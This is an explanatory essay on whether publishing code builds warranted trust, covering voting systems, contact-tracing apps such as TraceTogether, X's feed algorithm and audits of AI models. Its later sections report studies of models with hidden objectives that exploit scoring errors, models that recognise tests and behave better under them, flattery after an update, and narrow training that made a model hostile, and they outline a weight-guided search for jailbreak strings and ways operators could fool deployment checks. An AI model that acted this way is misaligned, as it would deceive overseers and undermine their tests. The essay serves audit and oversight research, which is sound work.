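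With voting, however, the attacker may be an insider who already has the code. Secrecy then hinders only the independent reviewers. If those reviewers do most of the testing, the insider's rate rises to λK/t, four times the open rate. The Swiss trapdoor was useful only to someone who controlled a server, and that person probably wouldn't have needed Swiss Post to publish the code. The argument for publication therefore seems strongest where the law requires protection from the operator itself.

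Slow repair favours attackers. Anderson repeats an old finding that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time someone reported them. He also describes giving a vendor a grace period before publishing a flaw, which the vendor spent entirely on arguing about which department was to blame. If an operator is slow to fix flaws, publishing the code could be worse than keeping it closed, because attackers can read about a flaw that is still open.

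Flaws can also be related to one another. The processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had been around for about 20 years, but they were so obscure that few people outside the payment industry had studied them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

Finally, an attacker needs only one flaw. Anderson imagines a system with a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one after about 1,000 hours, but a defender who had spent a million hours would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of having already found that flaw.

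### AI systems as reviewers

Until recently, a shortage of skilled reviewers limited what publishing code could achieve. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities have eased that shortage. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, such systems searched open-source programs containing planted flaws. They found 54 of these and repaired 43, and also found 18 real flaws. In January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the AI security company AISLE had found in code that people had been examining closely since Heartbleed.

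Language models can do more than the query that exposed the German server flaw, which matched a single known pattern. A model can compare a program with a description of what it should do, so it could in principle detect that an app keeps sending an old identifier when its specification requires a new one every two hours. This makes readable specifications more valuable, because the model needs one for the comparison.

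AI reviewers are not necessarily independent of one another. A thousand people who run the same model on the same code will probably miss many of the same flaws, much like the specialists with identical training. OpenAI says its tool Codex Security independently identified the code patterns behind four of six flaws that dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, fixed in one 2026 release. That is a good result, but running the tool again might not have found the other two.

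The burden of false reports falls largely on the people who have to check them. If a program has 1,000 functions and four contain a flaw, a tool that catches three of the four but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound functions will produce about 53 reports, only three of them real. These numbers are invented, but maintainers have had similar experiences. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real vulnerability.

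HackerOne, which runs bounties, suspended its Internet Bug Bounty for open-source software in April 2026. ICTjournal's *Bug Bounty Switzerland devient SignalFisher et abandonne le bug bounty autonome* (2026) reports that a leading Swiss provider has stopped offering stand-alone bounties, partly because of uncontrolled AI-generated findings. The provider now sells continuous testing that combines outside researchers, its own staff and AI. It had begun this change earlier and has a commercial interest in presenting stand-alone bounties as outdated.

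Large companies seem to be coping better. Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers over twelve months, compared with $17 million to 344 the year before, according to Netzwoche's *Microsofts Bug-Bounty-Programm verzeichnet Rekordjahr* (2026). The number of researchers paid rose by 63 per cent, while the average payment fell from about $49,000 to $36,000. Microsoft attributes the growth in reports partly to AI. Netzwoche adds that Swiss Post has also noticed more AI-assisted reports but has not said it is overloaded.

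The people who found the Swiss trapdoor and the German server flaw produced working attacks, which are much easier to check than written descriptions. Programmes that required a working attack could reject many bad reports automatically, but they would also exclude some real flaws, such as design errors that nobody can demonstrate without access to the whole system.

AI also helps attackers, and Anderson's example shows how it could favour either side. Suppose AI makes everyone a thousand times faster. The defender's million hours now do the work of a billion, enough to remove about 63 per cent of the million flaws. An attacker who starts afterwards would need about 2,700 unaided hours to find a flaw, up from 1,000, but with AI needs less than three. If the defender searches for ten times as long, only about 45 flaws remain, and the attacker needs about 22,000 hours even with AI. This assumes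 that defenders immediately repair every flaw they find and introduce no new ones, so real defenders would do worse.

An authority that publishes code it has never scanned therefore takes a greater risk than it would have in 2019. It would be safer to run the best available tools privately, fix what they find, and then publish early enough for outsiders to look for remaining flaws before the system goes into use. SignalFisher's chief executive says attackers may now exploit a vulnerability within hours of its discovery, so an operator that cannot repair flaws quickly gains much less from publishing.

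AI has probably weakened the case for keeping an app's code secret, since it makes decompiled programs easier to understand. Secrecy can still slow down outside attackers when the code runs on a server, because they have no program to scan. But it doesn't protect against insiders, and the public has to rely on the operator to scan the code and act on the results.

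## Whether published code led to warranted trust

Governments published code partly to win public trust, but nobody seems to have run an experiment that varied only whether the code was public and measured how people responded. The closest experiments varied other things, such as privacy promises or who runs the system. Whether people's trust was warranted is a separate question. In Singapore, the published code of the tracing app TraceTogether was fair evidence for one of the government's promises but no evidence for another.

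### What the app experiments tested

Many researchers used conjoint analysis, which measures how much each feature of a product matters to people by having them compare imaginary versions. In *Survey of Citizens’ Preferences for Combined Contact Tracing App Features During a Pandemic* (October 2022), Bito, Hayashi and colleagues had two groups of 500 people in Japan rank versions of a tracing app. In the group that imagined the government running the app, the operator's rights over the data accounted for about 43 per cent of the weight in people's rankings, public health benefits for 29 per cent, personal health benefits for 23 per cent and financial rewards for 5 per cent.

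Publication of the code was not one of the features. It was also not among the seven features tested on 1,521 people in *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles, 2023), or the six in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*. *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps* (Horvath, Banducci and James) found that people in Britain preferred a centralised system run by the National Health Service to a decentralised one, although decentralised systems give the operator less data. People may have been judging the institution more than the design.

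*Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals* (Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment, which took place outside the laboratory. The researchers showed Google advertisements for Louisiana's app about seven million times, with 14 wordings, and counted the clicks. Adding a privacy statement to the message "Reduce COVID infections" raised the odds of a click by 11 to 20 per cent, depending on the statement. But one of those statements, "App data stays on your device", lowered the odds by 38 per cent when added to "Get notified of COVID exposure".

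The statement was equally true in both advertisements, so the difference cannot reflect better or worse evidence about the app. A click also doesn't show that someone trusted the app, or even installed it. Only about one viewing in 250 led to a click, and the researchers could not see who then downloaded the app.

Promises about privacy can increase trust without increasing understanding. Before Ireland launched its contact-tracing app, researchers randomly gave some people a trial version with extra privacy assurances in bold type. Among the 821 people who used the trial app, average trust was 5.9 out of 7 with the assurances and 5.7 without them. People who saw the assurances also felt they understood the app better, but they did no better on questions about what it did. The Communication Initiative, a health communication network, describes another experiment in which telling people that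 the government was working hard to protect their privacy reduced their willingness to download a tracing app by about three percentage points.

Draper (2025), in *Digital Contact Tracing*, surveyed 101 American adults and found no clear link between understanding an app's privacy protections and trusting it. But in a sample this small, only a correlation of about 0.2 or more would be distinguishable from chance, so the survey could easily have missed a weaker one.

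Expert endorsement might be a better substitute for reading the code, but the closest evidence comes from research on vaccines. In *Medical Expert Endorsement Fails to Reduce Vaccine Hesitancy in U.K. Residents*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2023) used corrections endorsed by a group of medical experts to address common misconceptions. The corrections did not reduce hesitancy, although an earlier, similar study in Italy had a different result. People had heard a great deal about vaccines by 2021, so an endorsement of an unfamiliar app might have more effect.

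### From willingness to installation

Most of these studies asked people what they would do. *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App in Germany* compared 2,877 people's stated willingness to install Corona-Warn-App before its launch with whether they later reported installing it. The correlation was 0.6, so stated willingness accounted for only about a third of the variation in installation.

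Installation is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* describes a randomised experiment in which researchers paid people to install the German app and verified that they did. Payment, which gave people no new information about the app's safety, increased installations and tripled the number of people sharing data after 14 days, though the effect did not last.

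National adoption figures are even harder to interpret. Ayalon and colleagues cite rates of 24 per cent in Australia and 19 per cent in Germany about a month after launch. Germany, unlike Australia, had published its server code, but the two countries also differed in their outbreaks, publicity campaigns and much else. The German figure is also uncertain, because the survey of willingness found that 36 per cent of people aged 18 to 77 had installed the app by 10 July 2020.

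### Trust in internet voting

The *Event Report* (Pucelj, 2026) describes a survey in seven European countries in which 55 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women favoured full transparency of voting code. Women were more often unsure. Respondents ranked transparency as their second priority, after security. But the 207 respondents had chosen to take part, and more than 85 per cent had degrees. The survey also did not test whether publishing the code would make them trust a system more.

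Studies disagree about whether trust in technology or trust in institutions has more influence on voters. *Trust in government or in technology?* (2025), which includes an experiment in Estonia, found that trust in the technology had more influence than trust in government on whether people would vote online or in person. Kozminski University's *What drives internet voting* reports nearly the opposite, with trust in institutions having the strongest influence and trust in technology having little effect on behaviour. It adds that most people cannot assess a system's technical properties. If so, their trust in the technology may be mostly trust in whoever vouches for it.

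Giving voters a way to check a voting system can lower their trust in it. In *User Experience Design for E-Voting* (2021), a study of how people understood a voting app, the verification step mostly lowered trust, although it reassured some participants. One participant saw no reason to check the vote because they had already decided to trust the government. *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) discusses a possible explanation from earlier work by Pieters. People often rely on a familiar system without thinking about it, and a new system with new checks forces them to compare the two and decide whether to trust either.

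The closest comparison with code review comes from audits of American elections. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with 2,000 people. How officials conducted an audit, including who carried it out, affected confidence much more than what the audit found, unless it found exceptionally large errors. This is partly reasonable, since a careless audit that finds nothing is weak evidence. It also means an authority could raise public confidence by making a review look rigorous.

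### Checking that an app matches its code

Published code can support warranted trust in an app only if the app people are using came from that code. Build verification tests this, and for an Android app it works roughly as follows:

1. The checker downloads the source code for the exact version in the app store, along with the same versions of any outside software it includes.
2. The checker compiles the code with the same tools and settings as the developer.
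3. The checker copies the distributed app from a phone.
4. The checker sets aside the app's digital signature. The developer creates this with a secret key, so nobody else can reproduce it.
5. The checker compares everything else, file by file. If all the files are identical, the app came from the published code.

The second step is often the hardest. For example, a compiler may record the build time in the binary, so if the developer and the checker build the app at different times, the two files will differ even though the programs behave identically. The developer has to remove such differences in advance, which programmers call making the build reproducible. iPhone apps are harder to check because Apple encrypts the copies it distributes.

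One competent person can check the app for millions of users if the store gives everyone the same file. Someone who fears receiving a specially altered version would need to have their own copy checked.

Few of the tracing apps seem to have made it easy to check that the published code matched the app. The developers of SwissCovid, Switzerland's app, published instructions for comparing the Android version with its source code. GovTech's *6 things about OpenTrace* (2020) describes Singapore's release as a "generic codebase" that other countries could adapt, so nobody could expect it to compile into the TraceTogether app in the stores. In Australia, developers found that COVIDSafe's official code agreed with what they had learned by decompiling the app. That was useful evidence, but they could have missed a small difference that a file-by-file comparison would have caught. For India's Aarogya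 Setu, experts thought that the published code and the app differed substantially.

Among voting systems, Switzerland's has gone furthest toward checking that the program in use was built from the published code, because a Swiss ordinance now requires the groundwork for that check. But a match shows only where a program came from, so the 2019 Swiss Post system could have passed with the trapdoor still in it.

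### Why users cannot check a server

A user cannot carry out the third step for a server, because the operator never hands over a copy of the running program. Asking the server to identify its software does not help, because an altered version can report the hash of the published one. For example, an operator could publish code that deletes contact records after 21 days but run a version that keeps them, and the replies to phones could be identical. This problem would have remained if Australia had published COVIDSafe's server code, and it also arises when someone wants to verify which AI model a company is serving.

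Inspectors can watch a program being installed and return later to check it. Some processors can also sign a statement identifying the program they have loaded. Users then have to trust the inspectors or the processor's manufacturer, and neither method reveals whether someone has copied the data to another machine.

Designers can also reduce the need to trust the server. In apps based on Apple and Google's framework, the phones look for matches themselves, so the server never receives a list of anyone's contacts. Voting systems can let people check the result instead of the program. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) describes techniques that let voters check crucial parts of an election without having to trust its software, hardware or officials.

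These techniques usually rely on cryptography that few voters understand. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) argues that this conflicts with the legal standard Germany's constitutional court set in 2009, which requires that people be able to check an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". On this view, voters who are told to trust the mathematics still have to rely on a group they cannot check, though a different one.

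### TraceTogether and the police

From the start, Singapore's government expected that publishing the code of its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, would build trust. In March 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible for the app, said that making the code available would "enhance trust and collaboration", according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore government to open source contact-tracing protocol*. The government published the code in April. Several ministers then gave what an opposition speech published by the Workers' Party (2021) called "blanket assurances" that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

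On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state, told parliament that the police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations. His *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) cited the Criminal Procedure Code. Section 20 of that law, quoted in Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?*, lets police demand any computer data they consider "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The app's privacy statement changed the same day Tan replied.

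The next day Balakrishnan told parliament that the government had "open-sourced the code for public scrutiny", and admitted, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." Both remarks are in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021).

Reading the code could not have revealed the problem, which was who would be allowed to ask for the data and why. Suppose Alice's phone has recorded an encrypted identifier from Bob's. If Alice tests positive and uploads her records, the health ministry decrypts the identifier and phones Bob. If the police are investigating a crime, they can order Alice to hand over her phone, and the government can decrypt the same identifier for them. The app does exactly what its code specifies in both cases.

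The design did show, however, that the government could link the identifiers to people, so a careful reader could have asked who else in government might want to do so. GovTech openly described its system as a hybrid that stored records on phones but did contact tracing centrally. A reader could learn from this that police access was technically possible, but would have needed a lawyer to find out that it was legal. The Criminal Procedure Code was also public, but apparently nobody had checked the ministers' promise against it.

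Jacovi and colleagues describe trust as trust in a system to keep to a particular contract. TraceTogether's users relied on at least two such contracts. The first was that the app would record nearby phones and not location. The published code gave some support for this, although nobody could confirm that it matched the app. The second was that officials would use the records only for contact tracing. Trust in that promise was unwarranted from the beginning, even among people who had read all the published code.

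In *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (MDDI, 2021), the government acknowledged its error on 8 January and promised a law limiting police use of contact-tracing data to seven categories of serious offence. Parliament passed it on 2 February. In April 2022 the home affairs minister said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data for Criminal Investigations* (Shanmugam, 2022) that the police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May 2020. The law gave people better evidence about police access than the source code had, though parliament could still amend the law.

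The affair barely affected participation. In the month after the disclosure, 350 people asked the government to delete their data and more than 390,000 joined (Mothership, 2021). By 30 April, about 92 per cent of people over six were taking part and 1,155 had asked to leave, according to Balakrishnan's *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration* (2021). But Tatler Asia notes that uptake had risen after the government decided to require TraceTogether for entry to some public places. People who had lost all trust in the programme might therefore still have needed it to go shopping.

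Early uptake is also a poor test of openness. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) calls the app's 16 per cent uptake after two weeks disappointing "despite" measures that included opening the source code. But the government released the code about a week after that count, so publication could not have affected it.

### Misplaced trust and misplaced distrust

Some people trusted code because it was public, whether or not anyone had examined it. *Digital contact-tracing during the Covid-19 pandemic*, an analysis of newspapers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, quotes a Swiss article from April 2020 that said a program's source code was public "so that no one can implement a loophole in the software unnoticed". This assumes that someone will always notice a flaw in public code. The flaw in the German server code later went unreported for weeks or months, although the code was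 public.

People can also lose trust in an open system because they hear about its flaws, while a closed system keeps its reputation. Suppose two voting systems each begin with ten serious flaws. Outsiders report eight in the open system and only one in the closed system, and the operators fix each one. If newspapers cover every reported flaw, a voter who counts headlines will choose the closed system, even though it has nine flaws left and the open system has two.

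Something like this may have happened with iVote in New South Wales, where a weakness in the decryption proofs became public only in November 2019, almost eight months after researchers disclosed a similar one in Swiss Post's published code. Dutch officials also seem to have found that openness had a mixed effect on trust. In October 2020, slides about the Netherlands' tracing app from the Rijksinnovatiecommunity (2020), a government innovation network, marked the effect of open development on quality with a smiling face and its effect on trust with both a smiling face and a sad one.

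People can be right to lose trust in a system after a flaw is disclosed. The flaw may show that the system was built carelessly, and fixing it doesn't fix others with the same cause. After researchers found the first serious flaws in the Swiss system of 2019, reviewers found more, so people who had become suspicious of the rest of the code were right. How much trust to withdraw depends on the kind of mistake and the operator's response.

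Many people seem willing to let an operator repair a voting system after a security breach. When Pucelj asked what should happen after one, 45 per cent of respondents wanted to suspend the system, fix it and bring it back, and only 11 per cent wanted a permanent return to paper. The breach was hypothetical, and people might be less forgiving if a real one had affected their own votes.

### Relying on experts who can speak freely

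Almost nobody can check a voting system personally, so warranted public trust has to come mostly through other people. Benaloh and colleagues write that voters may check an election themselves or "place their trust in others of their choice". The argument for relying on others is that if competent people with different interests can all examine a system, and any of them can publish a serious flaw, their silence is some evidence that the system has none. A voter who doesn't understand the cryptography can rely on that evidence if they know that such people have looked hard and that nobody could have stopped them from speaking.

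The public learns much more from reviewers' silence when the reviewers are free to publish. In the earlier example, a program had a 50 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and reviewers would catch the flaw 80 per cent of the time. If they are free to publish and report nothing, that chance falls to about 17 per cent. Now suppose that the operator has to approve the same reviewers' reports and would suppress three out of four that revealed a serious flaw. The public would then hear nothing 80 per cent of the time even if the flaw existed, so silence would lower the chance only to about 44 per cent.

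This also explains why a government's word is a poor substitute. One participant in *User Experience Design for E-Voting* said, "if it is done by an authority, I will trust it." An honest, competent authority can still be wrong about its own system, as Singapore's ministers were. Authorities also have reasons to stay quiet about problems that an independent researcher would want to publish.

The argument is harder to defend when experts disagree. In 2019 Scytl's cryptographers said that criticism of their code rested on misunderstandings, while outside cryptographers said the code was unsafe. In Australia, the head of a respected research centre vouched for COVIDSafe, but a little-known developer reported that strangers could track its users. A member of the public who relied on job titles would have been wrong about COVIDSafe.

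Laypeople can judge experts without technical knowledge, for example by checking who pays each one and whose earlier warnings turned out to be right. Counting experts is less reliable, because ten people who repeat one colleague's analysis provide little more evidence than that colleague alone. The most useful sign is probably whether one side has produced something the other can test. For example, any competent programmer could run the fake proofs that exposed the Swiss trapdoor and report the result.

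No demonstration could have settled the dispute over how dangerous the trapdoor was in practice, because the answer depended on how far voters should trust Swiss Post's own staff. But the law required the system to withstand dishonest insiders, so voters could see that it had failed this requirement without deciding which experts had judged the risk better.

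## What an outside reviewer of an AI model can inspect

A voting system's source code contains the rules the system follows, so a patient expert can trace what happens to each vote. People write only a small part of an AI model. Most of it consists of weights, which are numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Publishing an AI system's code therefore reveals much less than publishing a voting system's code.

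### Code and weights

A tiny model shows the difference. Suppose a spam filter counts two words in each email and calculates

score = w₁ × (uses of "invoice") + w₂ × (uses of "prize")

A simple spam filter might add w₁ to an email's score for each "invoice" and w₂ for each "prize", then block any email that scores more than 1. If w₁ is 0.2 and w₂ is 1.5, a single "prize" gets an email blocked but a single "invoice" does not. Swapping the two weights reverses this, although the code is the same.

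A training program can set these weights by starting with random values, comparing the filter's decisions with people's labels for the same emails, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the errors. Language models learn in much the same way, except that they predict the next piece of text and have far more weights. The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a program of about 700 lines that can run Meta's Llama 2 models. By contrast, the model in xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) has 314 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Reading one per second would take about 10,000 years and reveal little, because a single weight rarely means anything on its own.

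A developer can disclose several things besides the weights:

| Disclosed | What a reviewer could learn | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code, which runs the model | How the system handles a request and which filters it applies | How the model responds |
| Training code | What the training rewarded | Whether the model learned what the developer intended |
| Training data | Whether it contains illegal, private or biased material, or the answers to tests | Which parts of it shaped a given response |
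| Model weights | Whatever experiments on the model can reveal | Whether users get this version, and with what instructions |
| Instructions given to the model | What the operator told it to do | Whether it complies |
| Internal test results | Known weaknesses and how the developer dealt with them | Problems nobody tested for |

Inspecting training data has already proved useful. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews of widely used training datasets that found child-abuse material others had overlooked. A model's instructions can matter as much as its training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and started publishing them.

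### What X published

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed several times. Between 2023 and 2026 it replaced many hand-written rules with a trained model, so readers can now learn less from each line of code about which posts people see.

In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, machine-learning models estimated how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed number of points and added up the results. The Knight First Amendment Institute called this the first time a major platform had published such a formula. A reply that the original author answered was worth as much as 75 retweets, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). But Fortune (2023) reported that the code relied on machine-learning models it did not define, and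 CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, noted that the model weights and data were missing. Outsiders therefore could not see which posts the models predicted would get replies.

The January 2026 version used a model based on Grok to make the predictions. X (2026) says it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". This time it withheld the points too, citing security reasons. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz told Engadget that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed. They could not use the published Grok-1 weights instead, because those came from a general model that xAI had not adapted for any particular task.

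| Release | Points for each action | Trained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Published | Missing | Missing |
| January 2026 | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| May 2026 | Missing | Small demonstration model only | Missing |
| August 2026 | Published | Live model's weights missing | Missing |

The demonstration model had only two layers, so people could check that the code ran but could not learn how the live feed ranked posts. The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and added filters and details of the model's configuration, according to the TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The release still left out several cutoff values and the instructions for some of the AI content checks.

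The missing weights matter even when the points are public. Around the end of November 2026, a predicted like earned a post 0.708 points and a predicted click on "not interested" cost it 55.72, according to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by a user who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. Suppose the model gives Alice a 10 per cent chance of liking a post and a 0.1 per cent chance of clicking "not interested". Counting only these two actions, the post scores

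0.1 × 0.708 − 0.001 × 55.72 ≈ 0.015

If the model's estimate of the second probability is 0.2 per cent instead, the score falls to about −0.041. A tenth of a percentage point determines whether the post gains or loses, and nobody outside the company can examine the weights that produce the estimate.

This also makes bias harder to find. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, argues that preferences once visible in the code are now built into the model, which has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. Outsiders could not confirm this from the release. Studying users gave better evidence of the feed's effects. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises research on nearly 5,000 users, which suggests that turning on the "For You" feed may make people's political opinions more conservative.

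Outsiders also could not be sure that the published code was in use. Mick could not tell whether a new penalty was active, because one switch was missing from the public code. In July Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns X, promised to publish all of X's code and invited outside reviewers to compare it with the live system, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). No such comparison seems to have appeared yet.

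### Black-box and white-box access

Reviewers with black-box access can only send a model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access also lets them inspect and experiment on its weights and internal activity. Casper and colleagues describe "grey-box" access in between, such as seeing the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and other information about how the developer built and deployed the model. When they wrote, the known external audits of leading models had used black-box access and limited documentation.

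Black-box tests can reveal failures, but passing them is weak evidence that a model has none. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. This limit applies only if the test requests resemble real ones. Random tests would also be very unlikely to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because they would almost never include the phrase.

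With the weights, a reviewer can search for failures more efficiently. Suppose the reviewer wants to know whether any wording will make a model give dangerous instructions:

1. The reviewer starts with a request that the model refuses.
2. The reviewer uses the weights to calculate how small changes to the request would affect the probability of a forbidden answer.
3. A program makes the most promising change and repeats the calculation.
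4. After many rounds, the request may contain a string of apparent nonsense that gets past the refusal.

A person is unlikely to think of such a string. Black-box testers can also search for one, but they have to estimate by trial and error what they could calculate if they had the weights.

White-box access also lets reviewers look for information inside the model. Suppose they want to know whether the model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access they can only compare its answers to users who claim different views, but white-box access also lets them train a simple classifier, called a probe, to guess the user's politics from the model's internal activity. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence that the model does not tailor its answers. But a single probe might fail just because it is too simple.

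Developers worry that reviewers with this much access could leak the weights. To prevent this, reviewers could work on the developer's premises or submit experiments remotely without copying anything. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a method in which the reviewer writes an experiment using a fake version of the model and data, and the owner decides whether to run it on the real ones. This protects the weights well, but the owner can refuse an experiment that might produce embarrassing results. Reviewers would need a way to appeal, or at least the right to publish a list of refused experiments.

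### What white-box methods have found

The most useful comparison so far of different levels of access comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. For example, the system gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three that had its weights and training data found the hidden objective, and the one that could only query the model did not.

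This result supports wider access but doesn't show how much it helps, because only one team was in the black-box group. The three successful teams also had the training data, which contained strong clues, so some of their success came from the data rather than from examining the weights.

A larger test in 2026, *AuditBench* by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, was less favourable to white-box methods. It used 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that the models did not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigated them with different sets of tools. White-box tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, perhaps because it had trouble interpreting their results, and human experts might have used them better.

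Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal activity produces its responses, can explain some behaviour in detail. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how a model wrote rhyming verse and found that it selected possible rhymes before starting a line. But they said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that it captured only part of the model's calculation in those cases. The same year, Google DeepMind researchers reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than a more elaborate technique that had been a focus of the field.

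These methods can give a reviewer a good lead, which experiments can then confirm. They cannot yet show that a model has no undiscovered dangerous behaviour. The explanations cover only part of what happens inside the model, and a probe trained on known examples of deception may miss deception that looks different internally.

### Specifications, repairs and tests

Reviewers of COVIDSafe could call its reuse of old identifiers a flaw because the design required new ones. Reviewers of an AI model often have no comparable rule. Some developers help by publishing descriptions of how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's *Model Spec*. When an update in April 2025 caused ChatGPT to flatter its users, critics could point to OpenAI's own rule against sycophancy. But OpenAI could not specify exactly how much praise a mediocre business plan should get.

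Exact rules also make stronger checks possible. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs require a precise definition of the property being proved, and nobody has a precise definition of "gives no dangerous advice" that covers every possible conversation.

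Flaws in a model are also harder to repair. SAP could fix the German server flaw by changing how one function handled error messages. A model has no single line to correct, so developers usually train it further on examples of the failure. Casper and colleagues warn that this may leave the underlying problem in place or create new ones. In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The experiment shows how far the effects of narrow training can spread, although it was not an attempted repair. A reviewer who confirms that a developer has fixed one problem should therefore repeat the other tests.

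Tests may be misleading if the model can recognise them. An ordinary program can also behave differently under test, but usually because somebody wrote a rule that a reviewer could find in the code. A model may learn to tell the difference in training without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models are probably better at this.

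In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested and then behaved unusually well. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but when Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Black-box testers could not have run this experiment. It may be one of the strongest reasons for giving reviewers white-box access, although the researchers could suppress only the patterns they had identified.

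### Checking which model users get

The equivalent of build verification for an AI service is showing that the model answering users is the one reviewers examined. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that outsiders currently cannot confirm this, even when the tools for inspecting a model are open source. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, was invited to help with X's code release and warned that publishing the running weights alone would not show which system X had released.

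If reviewers have a copy of the approved model, they can compare its answers with those of the service. They need more than one answer from each, because most models generate text partly at random. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin collected several answers to each prompt from both sources and tested whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. Their best method detected a typical substitution or alteration about 77 per cent of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt.

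Researchers tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's published weights. At the usual 5 per cent false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of these. The differences may have had an innocent cause, since companies often compress models to make them cheaper to run. But compression can change a model's behaviour, so a safety review of the original might not apply to the compressed version.

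A determined operator could defeat a test that compares the deployed model's answers with the approved model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, found that tests based on text alone are unreliable at detecting slightly compressed models or an operator that substitutes another model for only some requests. An operator that recognised the test prompts could send just those to the approved model. When the weights are private, only the developer can make the comparison, unless reviewers recorded enough of the approved model's answers during their examination.

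Hardware attestation relies on the computer chip instead. OpenMined describes a secure enclave, a protected processor with a secret key built in during manufacturing. The enclave calculates a hash of the software it is running and signs it with the key, so outsiders can check that the hash came from a genuine chip. For an AI service, the weights need a hash too, because the same program can run different models. Reviewers could record both hashes during the review, and users' software could refuse to connect to a machine that reported different ones.

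Attestation would be much stronger evidence than a statistical test if the chip's signing key stayed secret. In October 2025 a team of American researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel systems and used them to forge attestations. The attack required physical access to the server, which would be difficult for a stranger to get. But the company running the service, which is the one users want to check, already has it. Attestation also covers only what is inside the enclave, so the operator could still change the model's instructions or filters if they are stored elsewhere.

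### Open weights

A developer can avoid many of these problems by publishing the weights. Anyone with suitable equipment can then run white-box experiments, repeat other people's and publish the results without asking permission. The study of 31 services was possible only because Meta had released its weights. The developer also can't change a researcher's copy of the model partway through the work.

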